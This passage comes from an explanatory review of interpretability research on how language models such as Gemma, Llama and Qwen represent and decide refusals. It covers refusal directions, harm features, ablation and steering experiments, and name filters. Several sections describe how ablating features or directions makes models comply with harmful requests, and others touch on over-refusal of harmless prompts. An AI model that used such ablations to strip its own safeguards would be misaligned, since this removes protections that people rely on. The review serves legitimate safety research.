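The last two are harmless, answerable controls. The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They also tested a version of each that they had trained further, first to decline questions beyond its knowledge and then to decline harmful requests. They kept the 213 sets on which all six models refused the prompts they were meant to refuse and answered the rest.

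They computed one direction for each kind of refusal by averaging the differences between the refused prompts and their controls at the last token of the prompt. The two directions overlapped considerably. Their cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, peaked at 0.70 to 0.79 in a layer between a quarter and halfway through each model. In two newer models, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, it peaked at 0.78 and 0.72.

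Lindsey and colleagues had suggested that refusal directions may represent harm in general. But asking for a fictional character's phone number harms nobody, so the overlap suggests that part of such a direction represents declining for any reason. However, in the example above, both refused prompts ask about an individual and both controls ask about an institution, so some of the overlap could reflect that difference instead.

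Steering gives some evidence that the directions affect refusal. Adding either direction made the retrained Llama refuse many more of the control prompts. The effect was moderate in the retrained Qwen and small in the retrained Gemma.

Probes also transferred better from harmful prompts to unanswerable ones than the reverse. A probe trained to separate harmful prompts from their controls correctly classified 80% to 86% of the unanswerable prompts and their controls. A probe trained on unanswerable prompts was right on only 58% to 63% of the harmful ones, not far above guessing. Son and colleagues infer that refusals of harmful requests rely more on the shared component. A probe for harm may therefore also flag harmless questions that the model cannot answer.

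To study the reason a model gives for refusing, the researchers scaled both directions to the same length and removed the part they share. The remainders are exact opposites, so they form an axis with ignorance at one end and harm at the other. On one published pair of prompts, steering towards the ignorance end made the model attribute its refusal more to missing knowledge, and steering towards the harm end made it cite safety. This single illustration doesn't show how reliably the method works.

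The researchers also identified which words directions in the last layer of the retrained Llama make more or less likely. The shared direction favoured "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". On the axis between the two reasons, "presently" was at the ignorance end, and "illegal" and "privacy" were at the harm end.

This axis became prominent only in the final layers. Son and colleagues therefore describe the model as first committing to refusing and then specifying why, but they measured only the last token of the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues found unknown-entity features at the name itself, as early as layer 9 in Gemma 2 2B. The model can represent the cause of a refusal at an earlier position well before the last token reflects it, so the late split may reflect how the model words its reason rather than how it arrives at one.

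### Ignorance, learned rules and outside filters

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to describe each of 2,371 political figures, including activists and diplomats, in up to six languages. The request was harmless, and only the name and language changed. Of 156,486 responses, 3.3% were refusals. DeepSeek replied that it could not answer about Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and YandexGPT responded to a question about Hunter Biden, a son of the former US president, by referring the user to a web search.

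A refusal to discuss a named person can occur because the model lacks information about them, because it was trained not to discuss them, or because a separate program blocked the text.

In *Learning to Refuse*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to decline questions about particular people. They chose 466 people about whom Llama 3 8B could already answer at least 80% of their questions correctly, and marked about a tenth of them for privacy protection. The training replies declined questions about the protected people and included the person's name. In the version with the best overall score, the model lost 94% of its accuracy on new questions about the protected people, but also 32% of its accuracy on questions about the others. The loss for the others rose to 48% when the training replies were variants of "I don't know" with no name. When the researchers left out training on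 people the model should still discuss, it lost nearly all its accuracy on them too. A model can learn a rule about named people, but the rule easily spreads to everyone else. These scores count correct answers, so some of the losses may be wrong answers rather than refusals.

*Learning to Refuse* trains the refusals directly. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) instead relies on known-entity and unknown-entity features to make a model unlearn information.

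A filter outside the model can block names. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not produce the name "David Mayer". According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, it stopped partway through its answer, erased the text already on the screen and showed an error message. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes this to a hard-coded filter, which also covered a handful of other names. These included Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had been imprisoned for bribery. The models could produce the names without trouble through OpenAI's API, which developers use to access them. OpenAI removed the block on "David Mayer", saying that a tool had flagged the name by mistake.

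This filter worked much like a list of forbidden words. It blocked a name in any context, whichever person the name referred to, so a teacher with a student named David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Steering or ablating the model's features would not have removed the block.

Some simple checks should help to tell the three causes apart:

| Check | Ignorance | Learned rule | Outside filter |
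|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the reply | mentions missing information | declines to discuss the person, in varying words | an error or the same stock text each time |
| Adding a short biography to the prompt | the model answers | the model still refuses | the block remains |
| Running the model without the filter | the model still refuses | the model still refuses | the model answers |

Wording is the weakest check, because a model can learn a stock phrase or claim ignorance of someone it knows about. Noels and colleagues had little other evidence for most of the models. They treated error messages and identical replies to different prompts as signs of an outside filter, and all other refusals as the model's own. Only DeepSeek and Gemini produced errors, and only YandexGPT, GigaChat and, rarely, Wenxiaoyan gave stock replies. Every model also produced refusals of its own. The researchers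 could compare Gemini with its adjustable safety filters off and with the default filters on, and it refused clearly more often with the filters on. But the two runs used different versions of Gemini, so the filters may not explain the whole difference.

Some of the models' own refusals were only statements that the model did not know the person. Noels and colleagues suggest that even these could be a form of censorship, since the model could have made something up instead. A simpler explanation, based on the default "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, is that a chat model may decline to describe anyone it doesn't recognize, without having any rule about that person.

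Ignorance is a less convincing explanation for the national patterns in the audit. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, and DeepSeek and Qwen, both from Chinese companies, refused more often for Chinese figures than for others. These models probably know their own countries' politicians at least as well as foreign ones, so a learned rule or a filter is a more likely explanation.

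## Harm features that push Gemma and Llama towards refusal

The chat version of Gemma 2 2B will write a strategy for hugging a person if asked. When Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) added a feature for sexual content to its activations, it refused the same request, citing its rules against sexually explicit material. When they added a feature for domination instead, it refused, saying that a hug without consent is a physical assault. Their paper, *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, uses cases like this to study how a request activates the refusal direction.

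### Which features could tip a request into refusal

The researchers wrote three requests that Gemma answers but that they thought lay close to the boundary. One asked for the hugging strategy, one asked how to run a lab experiment on a new bacterium, and one asked how to get a client to pay for a service. For each request, they worked backwards from the refusal direction:

1. They found Gemma's refusal direction at layer 15 and the last token before the answer, using the method of Arditi and colleagues.
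2. They measured how much of the activation there lies along that direction: R = r̂ · x.
3. They computed the gradient g of R with respect to the activations at layer 5, for every token of the prompt. The gradient is the direction in which a small change at layer 5 would raise R fastest.
4. They scored every sparse autoencoder feature at layer 5 by the dot product of its direction d with the gradient, d · g, summed over the prompt's tokens.
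5. They added high-scoring features to the prompt's activations at layer 5, one at a time, and read the model's answer.

Suppose a one-token prompt has the gradient g = (2, −1). A fraud feature with direction (0.8, −0.6) scores 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2, and a greeting feature with direction (−0.6, 0.8) scores −1.2 − 0.8 = −2. Adding 0.1 of the fraud feature would raise R by about 0.22, and adding 0.1 of the greeting feature would lower it by about 0.2. These estimates hold only for small changes, so the last step is necessary.

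The score ignores how active a feature is, unlike the contributions in Claude's attribution graphs, so a feature can score highly on a request that doesn't activate it. The method finds concepts that would push the model towards refusal if they were present, which makes sense for requests that the model answers.

| Request | Some of the top five features | Refusal after adding one of them |
|---|---|---|
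| Hugging a person | sexual content, sexual violence, domination | sexual content: cites sexually explicit material |
| Testing a new bacterium | death, infectious disease, apocalypse | infectious disease: cites a potentially dangerous pathogen |
| Receiving a client's payment | scam, hiding, fake | scam: declines to explain how to scam people |

The lowest-scoring features for the hugging request included social gestures, farewells and greetings, which all suggest a harmless reading. For the same request, randomly chosen features affected R less than the top three did.

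Adding the refusal direction also made Gemma refuse all three requests, but the reasons it gave were less specific. It declined to explain how to get the client's payment while acknowledging that charging for a service is legitimate. The early features seem to change how the model interprets the request, as well as whether it refuses.

A reader of the post objected that models often refuse first and justify it afterwards, so the stated reason is weak evidence of the cause. Arditi agreed that models do this, but replied that in these cases the reasons matched the added features. Still, a strong "scam" feature might make the model mention scams whether or not it refused. The rise in R is better evidence that these features affect refusal than the wording is.

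Arditi also called the three prompts "very cherry-picked". He thought the method worked for prompts near the boundary, although even there it was sensitive to phrasing. For other prompts, he thought it gave less interpretable features. The choice of layer 5 was arbitrary. The researchers suspect that when the model already refuses a request, R is so high that its gradient carries little information. Their experiment therefore shows that these features can cause a refusal, but not that they cause refusals of plainly harmful requests.

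### Harm features and refusal features in seven categories

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied plainly harmful requests by suppressing features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used CatQA, a set of harmful questions in 11 categories, and kept the seven categories with refusal rates above 80%: illegal activity, child abuse, hate and violence, physical harm, economic harm, fraud and deception, and adult content. For each category, they took features close to the refusal direction and selected those with the largest estimated effect on whether the answer would begin with "I".

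They then sorted the features by overlap between categories rather than by label:

refusal features = features in all seven categories' sets

harm features of a category = the other features in its set

For example, if the fraud set contained "caution" and "scam" and the physical harm set contained "caution" and "weapon", then "caution" would be a refusal feature, and "scam" and "weapon" would be harm features. Seven features were common to all the categories in Gemma, and ten in Llama.

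The researchers first changed one group of features while holding the other at its original values. Changing the refusal features weakened refusal in every category, more than changing the category's own harm features did. In Llama, changing the harm features alone had little effect. But the test measured only their direct effect on the answer, because holding the refusal features fixed blocked the route through which harm features would be expected to act. Llama's harm features may therefore matter more than this result suggests.

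In a second test, the refusal features were free to respond. The researchers suppressed the harm features and measured the refusal features at the decision position:

suppression = (activation before − activation after) / activation before

For instance, if the refusal features' activation fell from 10 to 5.2, the suppression would be 48%. As a control, the researchers suppressed 100 times as many randomly chosen features.

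| Model | Features suppressed | Suppression of refusal features | Drop in probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | harm | 48% | 0.71 |
| Gemma | random | 5% | 0.06 |
| Llama | harm | 51% | 0.37 |
| Llama | random | 19% | 0.04 |

Harm features therefore help activate refusal features in both models. In Llama, most of their influence seems to pass through the refusal features. In Gemma, the researchers think harm features may also affect the answer directly, because many of them are active at the decision position.

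Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar division. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *Circuits Updates* that weakening one refusal feature restored most of the correct answers the model withheld from users with harmful aims, while weakening a harm-detection feature did not do so consistently.

Harm features and refusal features are less distinct than their names suggest. Yeo and colleagues chose both groups for their closeness to the refusal direction, and the average cosine similarity to it was nearly the same, at 0.23 for refusal features and 0.19 for harm features. A feature counts as a harm feature if it is missing from at least one of the seven categories' sets, so leaving out a category would have turned any feature missing only from that one into a refusal feature.

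Some harm features appeared in several categories and represented broad concepts such as violence, legal terminology and consequences. The researchers suggest that the model may go from harm to legality to consequences before it refuses, but they did not test that order.

### Backup features

*Beyond I’m Sorry, I Can’t*, by several of the same researchers, looked for small sets of features that a refusal depends on. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they searched for features that turned the refusal into compliance when ablated together, then discarded those that barely affected the probability of "I". Ablating the remaining features made Gemma comply with 33% of the prompts and Llama with 70%. The sets contained 2,538 different features in Gemma but only 110 in Llama. When the researchers ablated an equal number of randomly chosen active features, the outcome changed for only five prompts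 in Gemma and none in Llama.

Many of the selected features (77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma) were inactive on the prompts for which the search had selected them. When the researchers left these features out of the ablation, the number of prompts with which the model complied fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, even though ablating an inactive feature should have no effect. They concluded that the inactive features were backups that switched on when the ablation removed the active ones.

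Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signal exceeds 4. Feature A normally contributes 5 and keeps feature B switched off. Ablating A lets B switch on and contribute 5, so the model still refuses. Ablating B alone changes nothing because it was already off. Only ablating both makes the model comply.

Backups are one reason an ablation that changes nothing is hard to interpret. An ablation that changes the answer is more informative, provided that a random control does not change it too.

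The evidence for backup harm features in Llama is weaker than it first appears. After the researchers ablated the active features, 74% of the silent ones switched on at system tokens, and about 97% of those did so at the marker that begins the text. These models pass information only from earlier tokens to later ones, and the marker comes before the request, so features that switch on there cannot be detecting harm in the request, although they can still affect later tokens. Yeo and colleagues excluded this marker from their analysis because its activations are abnormally large and uninformative. In Gemma, the silent features switched on at a wider range of tokens, and only 16% of the activity was at the opening marker.

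The researchers also raised the activation of these silent features at the opening marker on harmless requests. Gemma called meditation potentially harmful, and at higher activations refused to discuss it. Llama's text broke down into phrases with repeated "no"s. In Gemma, at least, the features can push the model towards refusal even when the request is harmless.

The researchers then searched for features that interact with the first group. In Llama, ablating only these new features produced compliance on 330 of the 372 prompts where ablating the active features had worked. Doing so also switched off an average of 12% of the active features in the first group and reduced the activation of the rest by 81%, so the two groups do not cause refusal independently. In Gemma, ablating the new features produced compliance on only eight prompts and barely affected the first group. The researchers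 infer that refusal is more spread out in Gemma.

### How reliable are the labels?

Most of these features' names come from labels that a language model wrote based on the texts that activate each feature most. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats such labels as hypotheses to be tested on further examples.

Even the clear results from the three borderline prompts required some relabelling. The automatic label for the "death" feature referred to protests and law enforcement, but Lee and colleagues renamed it after seeing that it was most active around words related to death. Another high-scoring feature, on the bacterium request, was vaguely labelled as phrases about complex causes and effects, and the researchers couldn't interpret it. That label missed the part most relevant to refusal. A reader who looked through the feature's examples noticed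 that many described processes ending in something terrible, such as cancer or poisoning.

Features that matter for refusal often have labels with no obvious connection to harm. Of the 110 such features in Llama, *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* grouped 26 under punctuation or programming, 14 under violence, safety or sexual themes, and 59 under miscellaneous. The researchers suggest that the texts used for labelling may have been unsuitable, or that these features represent general grammar.

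Alternatively, ablating these features may disrupt the model more generally. Feature ablation raised Llama's error in predicting ordinary text from 2.46 to 3.35, while removing the refusal direction left it at 2.46. Some features may have been selected because they affect how the model processes any text, including the request.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found a similar mixture in Gemma 2 9B. Only three of the top 15 features in one set had labels directly about harm, but ablating features from the set reduced refusals of harmful prompts and had little effect on the comparison prompts.

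A feature's label can also be misleading even when it seems to fit. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a feature associated with words such as "sorry" that was active on 97% of refusals. But the refusals never used those words, and strengthening the feature did not make answers begin with them.

*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* also compared labels with activations directly. Three annotators saw the descriptions and top examples of 70 features and chose which of five kinds of unsafe request, if any, each feature related to. The majority choice agreed with the kinds of request that actually activated the feature only 13.42% of the time.

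The annotators judged a feature by the texts that activated it most, while the comparison counted any activation, however weak, so this low figure doesn't mean that 87% of the labels were wrong. Of the 23 randomly chosen features that activated on at least one kind of unsafe request, 15 activated on all five. A feature that activates across every harm category may therefore be responding to something as ordinary as punctuation, so breadth alone doesn't show that a feature represents general harm.

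Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that features that recur across training runs have more accurate automatic labels. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that another method of describing activations in words is more often correct about the broad topic than about particular entities. If the same is true of feature labels, the label "infectious disease" is more likely to be correct than a label naming one virus.

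Yeo and colleagues tested the effects of features before interpreting them, because a feature with a plausible label might have no causal role. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) also selected features without using their labels, in its defence against attacks on refusal. The researchers still found it hard to explain the model's behaviour from the individual features they selected.

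### Entities, categories or general harm?

Most of the harm features in these experiments are broader than a specific entity but narrower than general harm. "Scam" and "sexual violence" correspond to categories of harm. "Infectious disease" is a topic that becomes harmful only with certain requests, much as "bomb" had to be combined with "make" in Claude. The feature labelled "dangerous", which scored highly on the payment request, may be closer to general harm. None of the main examples represents a particular pathogen, weapon or person.

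However, the searches were unlikely to find entity features. The three borderline requests name no substance or person. Yeo and colleagues averaged each feature's effect over all the questions in a category, so a feature for one poison would rank low if few questions mentioned that poison. The dictionaries were also much smaller than the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Gemma dictionaries in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* had about 65,000 features per layer. A smaller dictionary is less likely to have a separate feature for a rare entity such as sarin, and may represent it only through a broader feature for poisons or weapons.

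The features shared by all seven categories do not clearly represent general harm either. Many of their labels concern caution or approval, which fits a role in refusal, but one in Llama concerns violence and another advertising. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested general harm more directly by ablating a harm direction at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The refusal rate was 94.5% before the ablation and fell substantially after it, which suggests that a broad representation of harm contributes to refusal. But a direction learned from many kinds of harmful request may combine several category features, and ablating it could weaken all of them at once.

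## Whether each category of harm has its own refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal direction from a mixture of harmful requests. If a model used one direction to refuse requests for fraud and another to refuse requests for hate speech, the direction computed from the mixture would contain some of both, and removing it could weaken both kinds of refusal. Researchers have therefore computed separate directions for different kinds of refusal and tested whether each one controls only its own kind.

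### Comparing two directions

The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two directions but not on their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

Suppose a toy model has three-dimensional activations, with a fraud direction f = (4, 3, 0) and a hate speech direction h = (4, 0, 3). Their dot product is 16 and both have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 16 / 25 = 0.64, or an angle of about 50 degrees.

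Activations have thousands of dimensions, so two unrelated directions are almost always close to a right angle. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, puts the similarity expected by chance at about 0.01 for the open model OLMo 3 7B, so even a similarity of 0.3 is a substantial overlap. However, researchers often subtract the same average activation for harmless prompts from every category's average, which makes the directions more similar even if the categories are unrelated.

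Now suppose that the toy model refuses whenever the first number exceeds 1, and that a harmless request is at (0, 0, 0). Adding either f or h raises the first number to 4, so the model refuses. Removing h moves a hate speech request from (4, 0, 3) to (0, 0, 0), and the model complies. Removing f moves the same request only to (1.44, −1.92, 3), and the model still refuses. A single rule based on the first number can therefore produce ablation results that look like evidence of separate refusal mechanisms for fraud and hate speech.

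### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares refusal directions from 11 sets of prompts, only some of which are harm categories. Seven sets concern safety or content policy: hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice, two mixed sets of harmful requests, and prompts from XSTest, a test of over-refusal. The other four contain requests that treat the model as human, leave out necessary information, have no definite answer, or need abilities the model lacks. For each set, the researchers computed a direction using Arditi and colleagues' method, from 32 prompts that called for refusal and 32 harmless ones.

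In Gemma 2 9B, the directions formed two clusters that matched this division. Some of the similarities were:

| Directions compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and crime | 0.92 |
| Hate speech and inappropriate topics | 0.86 |
| Hate speech and unqualified advice | 0.75 |
| Hate speech and incomplete requests | 0.42 |
| XSTest and incomplete requests | −0.06 |

The refusal directions for hate speech and crime are only about 23 degrees apart. Even this small gap is probably real, because directions from repeated samples of hate speech prompts had an average similarity of 0.99. But most of the variety in the full comparison is between refusals of harmful requests and refusals for other reasons.

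The directions could differ because the prompts had different topics. The researchers found that each set of prompts covered many topics, and all 11 included politics and law. They also rewrote prompts to invite a different kind of refusal on the same topic. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, steering with the new direction made Gemma cite its limitations in 26 of 50 responses, up from 6. Two of the six kinds of rewriting did not produce the intended change, so the researchers only partly separated topic from refusal type.

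At the highest strength, steering with any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. Each one made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 93% of harmless ones, which left little room for the directions to differ. At a lower strength, the hate speech and crime directions made Gemma refuse all the harmless prompts, while the direction for incomplete requests made it refuse 47%. At half that lower strength, the hate speech and crime directions still had similar effects, making Gemma refuse 65% and 66% of harmless prompts.

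Ablation gave a less uniform result. Removing one direction derived from safety prompts eliminated Gemma's refusals in the test sets for hate speech, crime and inappropriate topics, but Gemma still refused 34% to 45% of the prompts in the four sets unrelated to safety. This suggests that the harm categories share a mechanism and that the other kinds of refusal depend partly on something else.

Results for directions from individual categories seem to contradict this. On a mixed pool of prompts that Gemma had refused, removing the crime direction turned 14.1% of the refusals into answers, while removing the hate speech direction turned only 0.4%. The hate speech direction very probably did not control refusals of hate speech either, because removing it changed just 0.6% of the refusals in the seven safety and content-policy sets combined. The effect also depended heavily on which prompts were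 used to find the direction. A direction from 32 harmful prompts in the WildGuardMix dataset changed 1.8% of the refusals, while one from another 32 prompts in that dataset changed 75.8%. A direction's failure to affect other categories is therefore weak evidence that the categories have separate mechanisms.

### Shared features and category-specific additions

The same researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for what the directions have in common. For each of the 11 sets, they ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. They averaged the directions of the top ten features to get a steering vector, which increased refusals in much the same way as the original directions. Randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

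At layer 20 of Gemma, the lists of the top 1,000 features for hate speech and crime had 951 features in common. At most 767 features can appear in all 11 lists, because two of the lists share only that many, so the paper's reported figure of 893 must be wrong. An overlap of 767 would still be large, but only about 90 features in a dictionary of this kind are active at a typical token, so a list of 1,000 may include many that barely distinguish refusals from answers.

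Some of the shared features had labels such as harmful requests and illicit content. Hate speech prompts also involved features labelled as harassment and threats, and crime prompts involved features labelled as requests for criminal instructions. These labels depended on which prompts the labelling model was given. It labelled one shared feature as requests for harmful public messages when given examples from all the datasets, but as requests for unsupported formats when given only prompts about a model's abilities.

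The additions may affect the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. When the researchers steered Gemma with the direction for requests that treat it as human, Gemma cited its own limitations in every classified response. With the crime direction, it cited safety or ethics in 88% of the responses. The hate speech direction also produced mostly safety refusals, so this classification does not show a distinct refusal style for each harm category.

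### Category signals without general harm

A more direct test is to remove what all the harm categories share and see whether the remainder still affects the model. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, did this in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using the 11 categories of CatQA:

1. For each category, they collected 100 pairs of similar prompts, such as a request for a fake invoice scheme and a request for an honest invoice process. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one.
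2. They took the difference between the harmful and harmless averages at the last token of the request, which gave a category vector v.
3. They did the same with 100 pairs drawn from all the categories, which gave a general harm vector g.
4. They removed the part of v that lay along g:

category residual = v − (v · ĝ) ĝ

Here ĝ is g scaled to length 1. In the toy model, if ĝ is (1, 0, 0), the residual of the fraud direction (4, 3, 0) is (0, 3, 0). By construction, each residual is at a right angle to the general harm direction at the same layer.

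The researchers then added the residuals to the activations for up to 100 harmless instructions that the model normally answered. If a category affected the model only through the general harm vector at that layer, its residual should have had no effect.

Most residuals did affect general harm in later layers. Park and colleagues added each one at a single layer, at the last token of the request, and measured the cosine similarity between the activations at each later layer and that layer's general harm vector. The average similarity usually increased more than it did with five random directions that were also at right angles to general harm. The increase tended to be largest when they added the residual in the middle to later layers, and it grew with the strength of the addition.

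This is possible because each layer can transform one kind of information into another. A later layer might detect the 3 in the toy model's fraud residual, (0, 3, 0), and add 1.5 to the first number, producing (1.5, 3, 0). The model would then represent general harm even though nobody had added it. This fits Lindsey and colleagues' proposal that specific harms activate a more general representation in Claude.

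The researchers measured judged harmfulness by asking each model whether a harmless instruction could cause harm and counting how often a residual changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects. Those for the other five categories, which included malware and fraud, had little or no effect. The categories ranked similarly across models, with correlations from 0.89 to 0.97.

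Residuals also caused some refusals, but the ranking of categories varied more, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.80. The adult content residual caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama. A residual could also affect judgement and refusal very differently. In Qwen, the residual for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of instructions judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1%. The illegal activity residual raised that share by 5.1 points and made the model refuse 7.1%.

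The researchers used random directions as controls only when measuring the effect on general harm. The other two tests had no such control, so some of the refusals in them could have come from disturbing the activations rather than from the category itself. Disturbance is less likely to explain the large effects on judged harmfulness, because the researchers gave all the residuals the same length within a model, and the ranking of categories held up on a second set of 100 instructions.

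The residuals may represent topic as well as harm. One published pair for adult content contrasted a pornographic screenplay with a romantic one, so subtracting the harmless prompt left the sexual content in the vector. The model may then have judged an instruction harmful because its activations indicated sexual content. If the harmful and harmless prompts for fraud were better matched, the fraud residual may have had small effects because the general harm vector already contained most of what made those requests harmful.

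General harm could also occupy more than one direction. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 55 narrow kinds of harm in Llama 3.1 8B. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation captured by the probes' directions. But when the researchers removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe, the new probe still detected harm accurately. Each original probe used only ten harmful and ten safe prompts, so its exact direction may be unreliable. If the result holds, subtracting one general harm vector from each category's vector could leave some general harm in what remains.

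An experiment could distinguish these explanations by adding a category residual while holding general harm at its normal level in later layers. The refusals would stop if the category acts only through general harm, and continue if it has another route to refusal.

### Harmful requests and requests about the model itself

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* compares requests for dangerous or illegal help with requests for Gemma's hidden instructions and safety rules ("self-reference prompts"). The researchers trained one linear classifier to separate harmful requests from ordinary questions and another to separate self-reference prompts from the same questions. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the two classifiers' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.252, an angle of about 75 degrees. Ablation can test more directly whether the two kinds of refusal depend on different features.

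The researchers then ablated the 250 features that most distinguished each kind of prompt from ordinary questions:

| Features ablated at layer 20 | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of self-reference prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Features for harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| Features for self-reference prompts | 95% | 35% |

Gemma answered the ordinary questions throughout, and ablating random features did not change the refusal rates. Each set of features therefore mainly affected its own kind of refusal. This is stronger evidence of a functional difference than the angle is.

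The 35% figure overstates how much Gemma complied, because it was measured by looking for typical refusal phrases, which evasive replies can lack. According to a language model's classification of the same replies, ablation mostly replaced formal refusals with evasions. Before ablation, 65% of the replies to self-reference prompts were refusals and 35% were evasions. Afterwards, 40% were refusals, 50% were evasions and only 10% were neither.

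The effects also changed with depth. At layer 9, ablating features for self-reference prompts had some effect on those prompts, but ablating features for harmful requests had almost no effect on harmful requests. At layer 31, ablating features for harmful requests weakened both kinds of refusal. The researchers favour an explanation with two separate circuits over one in which two detectors feed a shared refusal mechanism. However, the effect at layer 31 would also be expected if the two routes met late in the model.

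The percentages are imprecise because the experiment used only 10 prompts per category to find the directions and 10 to 20 to test the ablations. A more important limitation is that self-reference isn't a category of harm. The experiment shows that Gemma can refuse for different reasons through partly different features, but not that fraud and hate speech have separate features for refusal.

### Cones of refusal directions

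All these directions came from comparing two groups of prompts. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues instead searched for any direction that controlled refusal, even one that such a comparison would miss. They started from a random direction and adjusted it repeatedly until adding it caused refusals and removing it prevented them, with little effect on answers to harmless requests.

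This search also found a direction with somewhat smaller side effects than the one found by averaging. Removing it lowered scores on a truthfulness test 40% less, on average, than removing the averaged direction did. Part of the averaged direction must therefore affect something other than refusal.

The researchers then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every mixture of a few perpendicular basis directions with no negative amounts:

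r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, where every λ is at least 0 and they are not all 0

In two dimensions, if b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper-right quarter of the plane. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8). The cone counts as a refusal cone only if every direction in it controls refusal, not just its two edges.

The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. To test a cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and measured how often removing each one led to harmful answers. In cones with more dimensions, removing the weakest directions led to harmful answers less often, especially in smaller models. Many directions can therefore control refusal, but none of the cones' dimensions corresponds to a known harm category.

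Refusal directions can affect each other even when they are perpendicular. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the averaged one, and removing either direction reduced the other's presence in later layers, much as a category residual can strengthen the representation of general harm in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition than perpendicularity, called representational independence, which two directions meet if removing either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer.

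The search found several directions that nearly met this condition and still affected refusal more than random directions did. Removing more of them together made Gemma 2 2B answer more harmful requests, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the averaged direction. Removing averaged directions from several layers did not produce a similar increase, so the independent directions seem to affect different parts of the mechanism.

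Independent refusal directions could still contribute to the same decision. Suppose a model refuses when a + b exceeds 4, where a and b are a request's values along two directions, and a request has a = 3 and b = 3. Removing either value leaves the other unchanged, so the two are independent in this sense, but the model adds them to make one choice. The search also used the same target answers for every direction, which may have kept it from finding more distinct mechanisms.

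### Do different directions mean different mechanisms?

The angle between two directions can make them seem more different than they are. If both have length 1 and their cosine similarity is c, the part of each that lies along the line midway between them has length

√((1 + c) / 2)

Son and colleagues studied refusals from ignorance and from harm, and this shared part was 0.92 to 0.95 in the layer where the two directions were most alike. It is about 0.98 for Gemma's hate speech and crime directions, and 0.79 even for two directions 75 degrees apart. But the size of each part doesn't show which one the model uses, and a small component could still determine whether it refuses.

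The many directions found may change how a model refuses, while a shared mechanism decides whether it refuses. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* provides the most direct support for this. In its experiment, the average difference in activations between harmful requests and ordinary questions was added to the activations for self-reference prompts, which Gemma already refused. Safety-related words and phrases rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same size gave 1.13 to 2.16. The decision to refuse hardly changed, with Gemma still refusing more than 80% of the prompts, but it now described disclosure as potentially harmful. The count included phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase came from more formulaic refusals. Adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests changed the wording much less.

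This reply does not explain why ablating one set of features can stop one kind of refusal and spare another, or why category residuals cause refusals of harmless requests. Separate detectors that feed a shared decision about whether to refuse would explain both results. Removing the detector for harmful requests would leave refusals of self-reference prompts intact, while strengthening either detector could trigger a refusal. The detectors could also pass on information that affects the refusal's wording.

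Reblitz-Richardson tested how much information affects OLMo's decision to refuse by swapping parts of its activations between 42 pairs of matched requests. Swapping more of the model's moral information had a larger effect on its moral judgements, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about the level produced by swapping a single harm direction. This is consistent with refusal in OLMo depending on only a narrow part of its information about harm. However, about three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral information, and some of that could be specific to harm categories. In Llama 3.1 8B, a broader range of moral information affected refusal. The sample was too small to settle the question for Qwen 2.5 7B.

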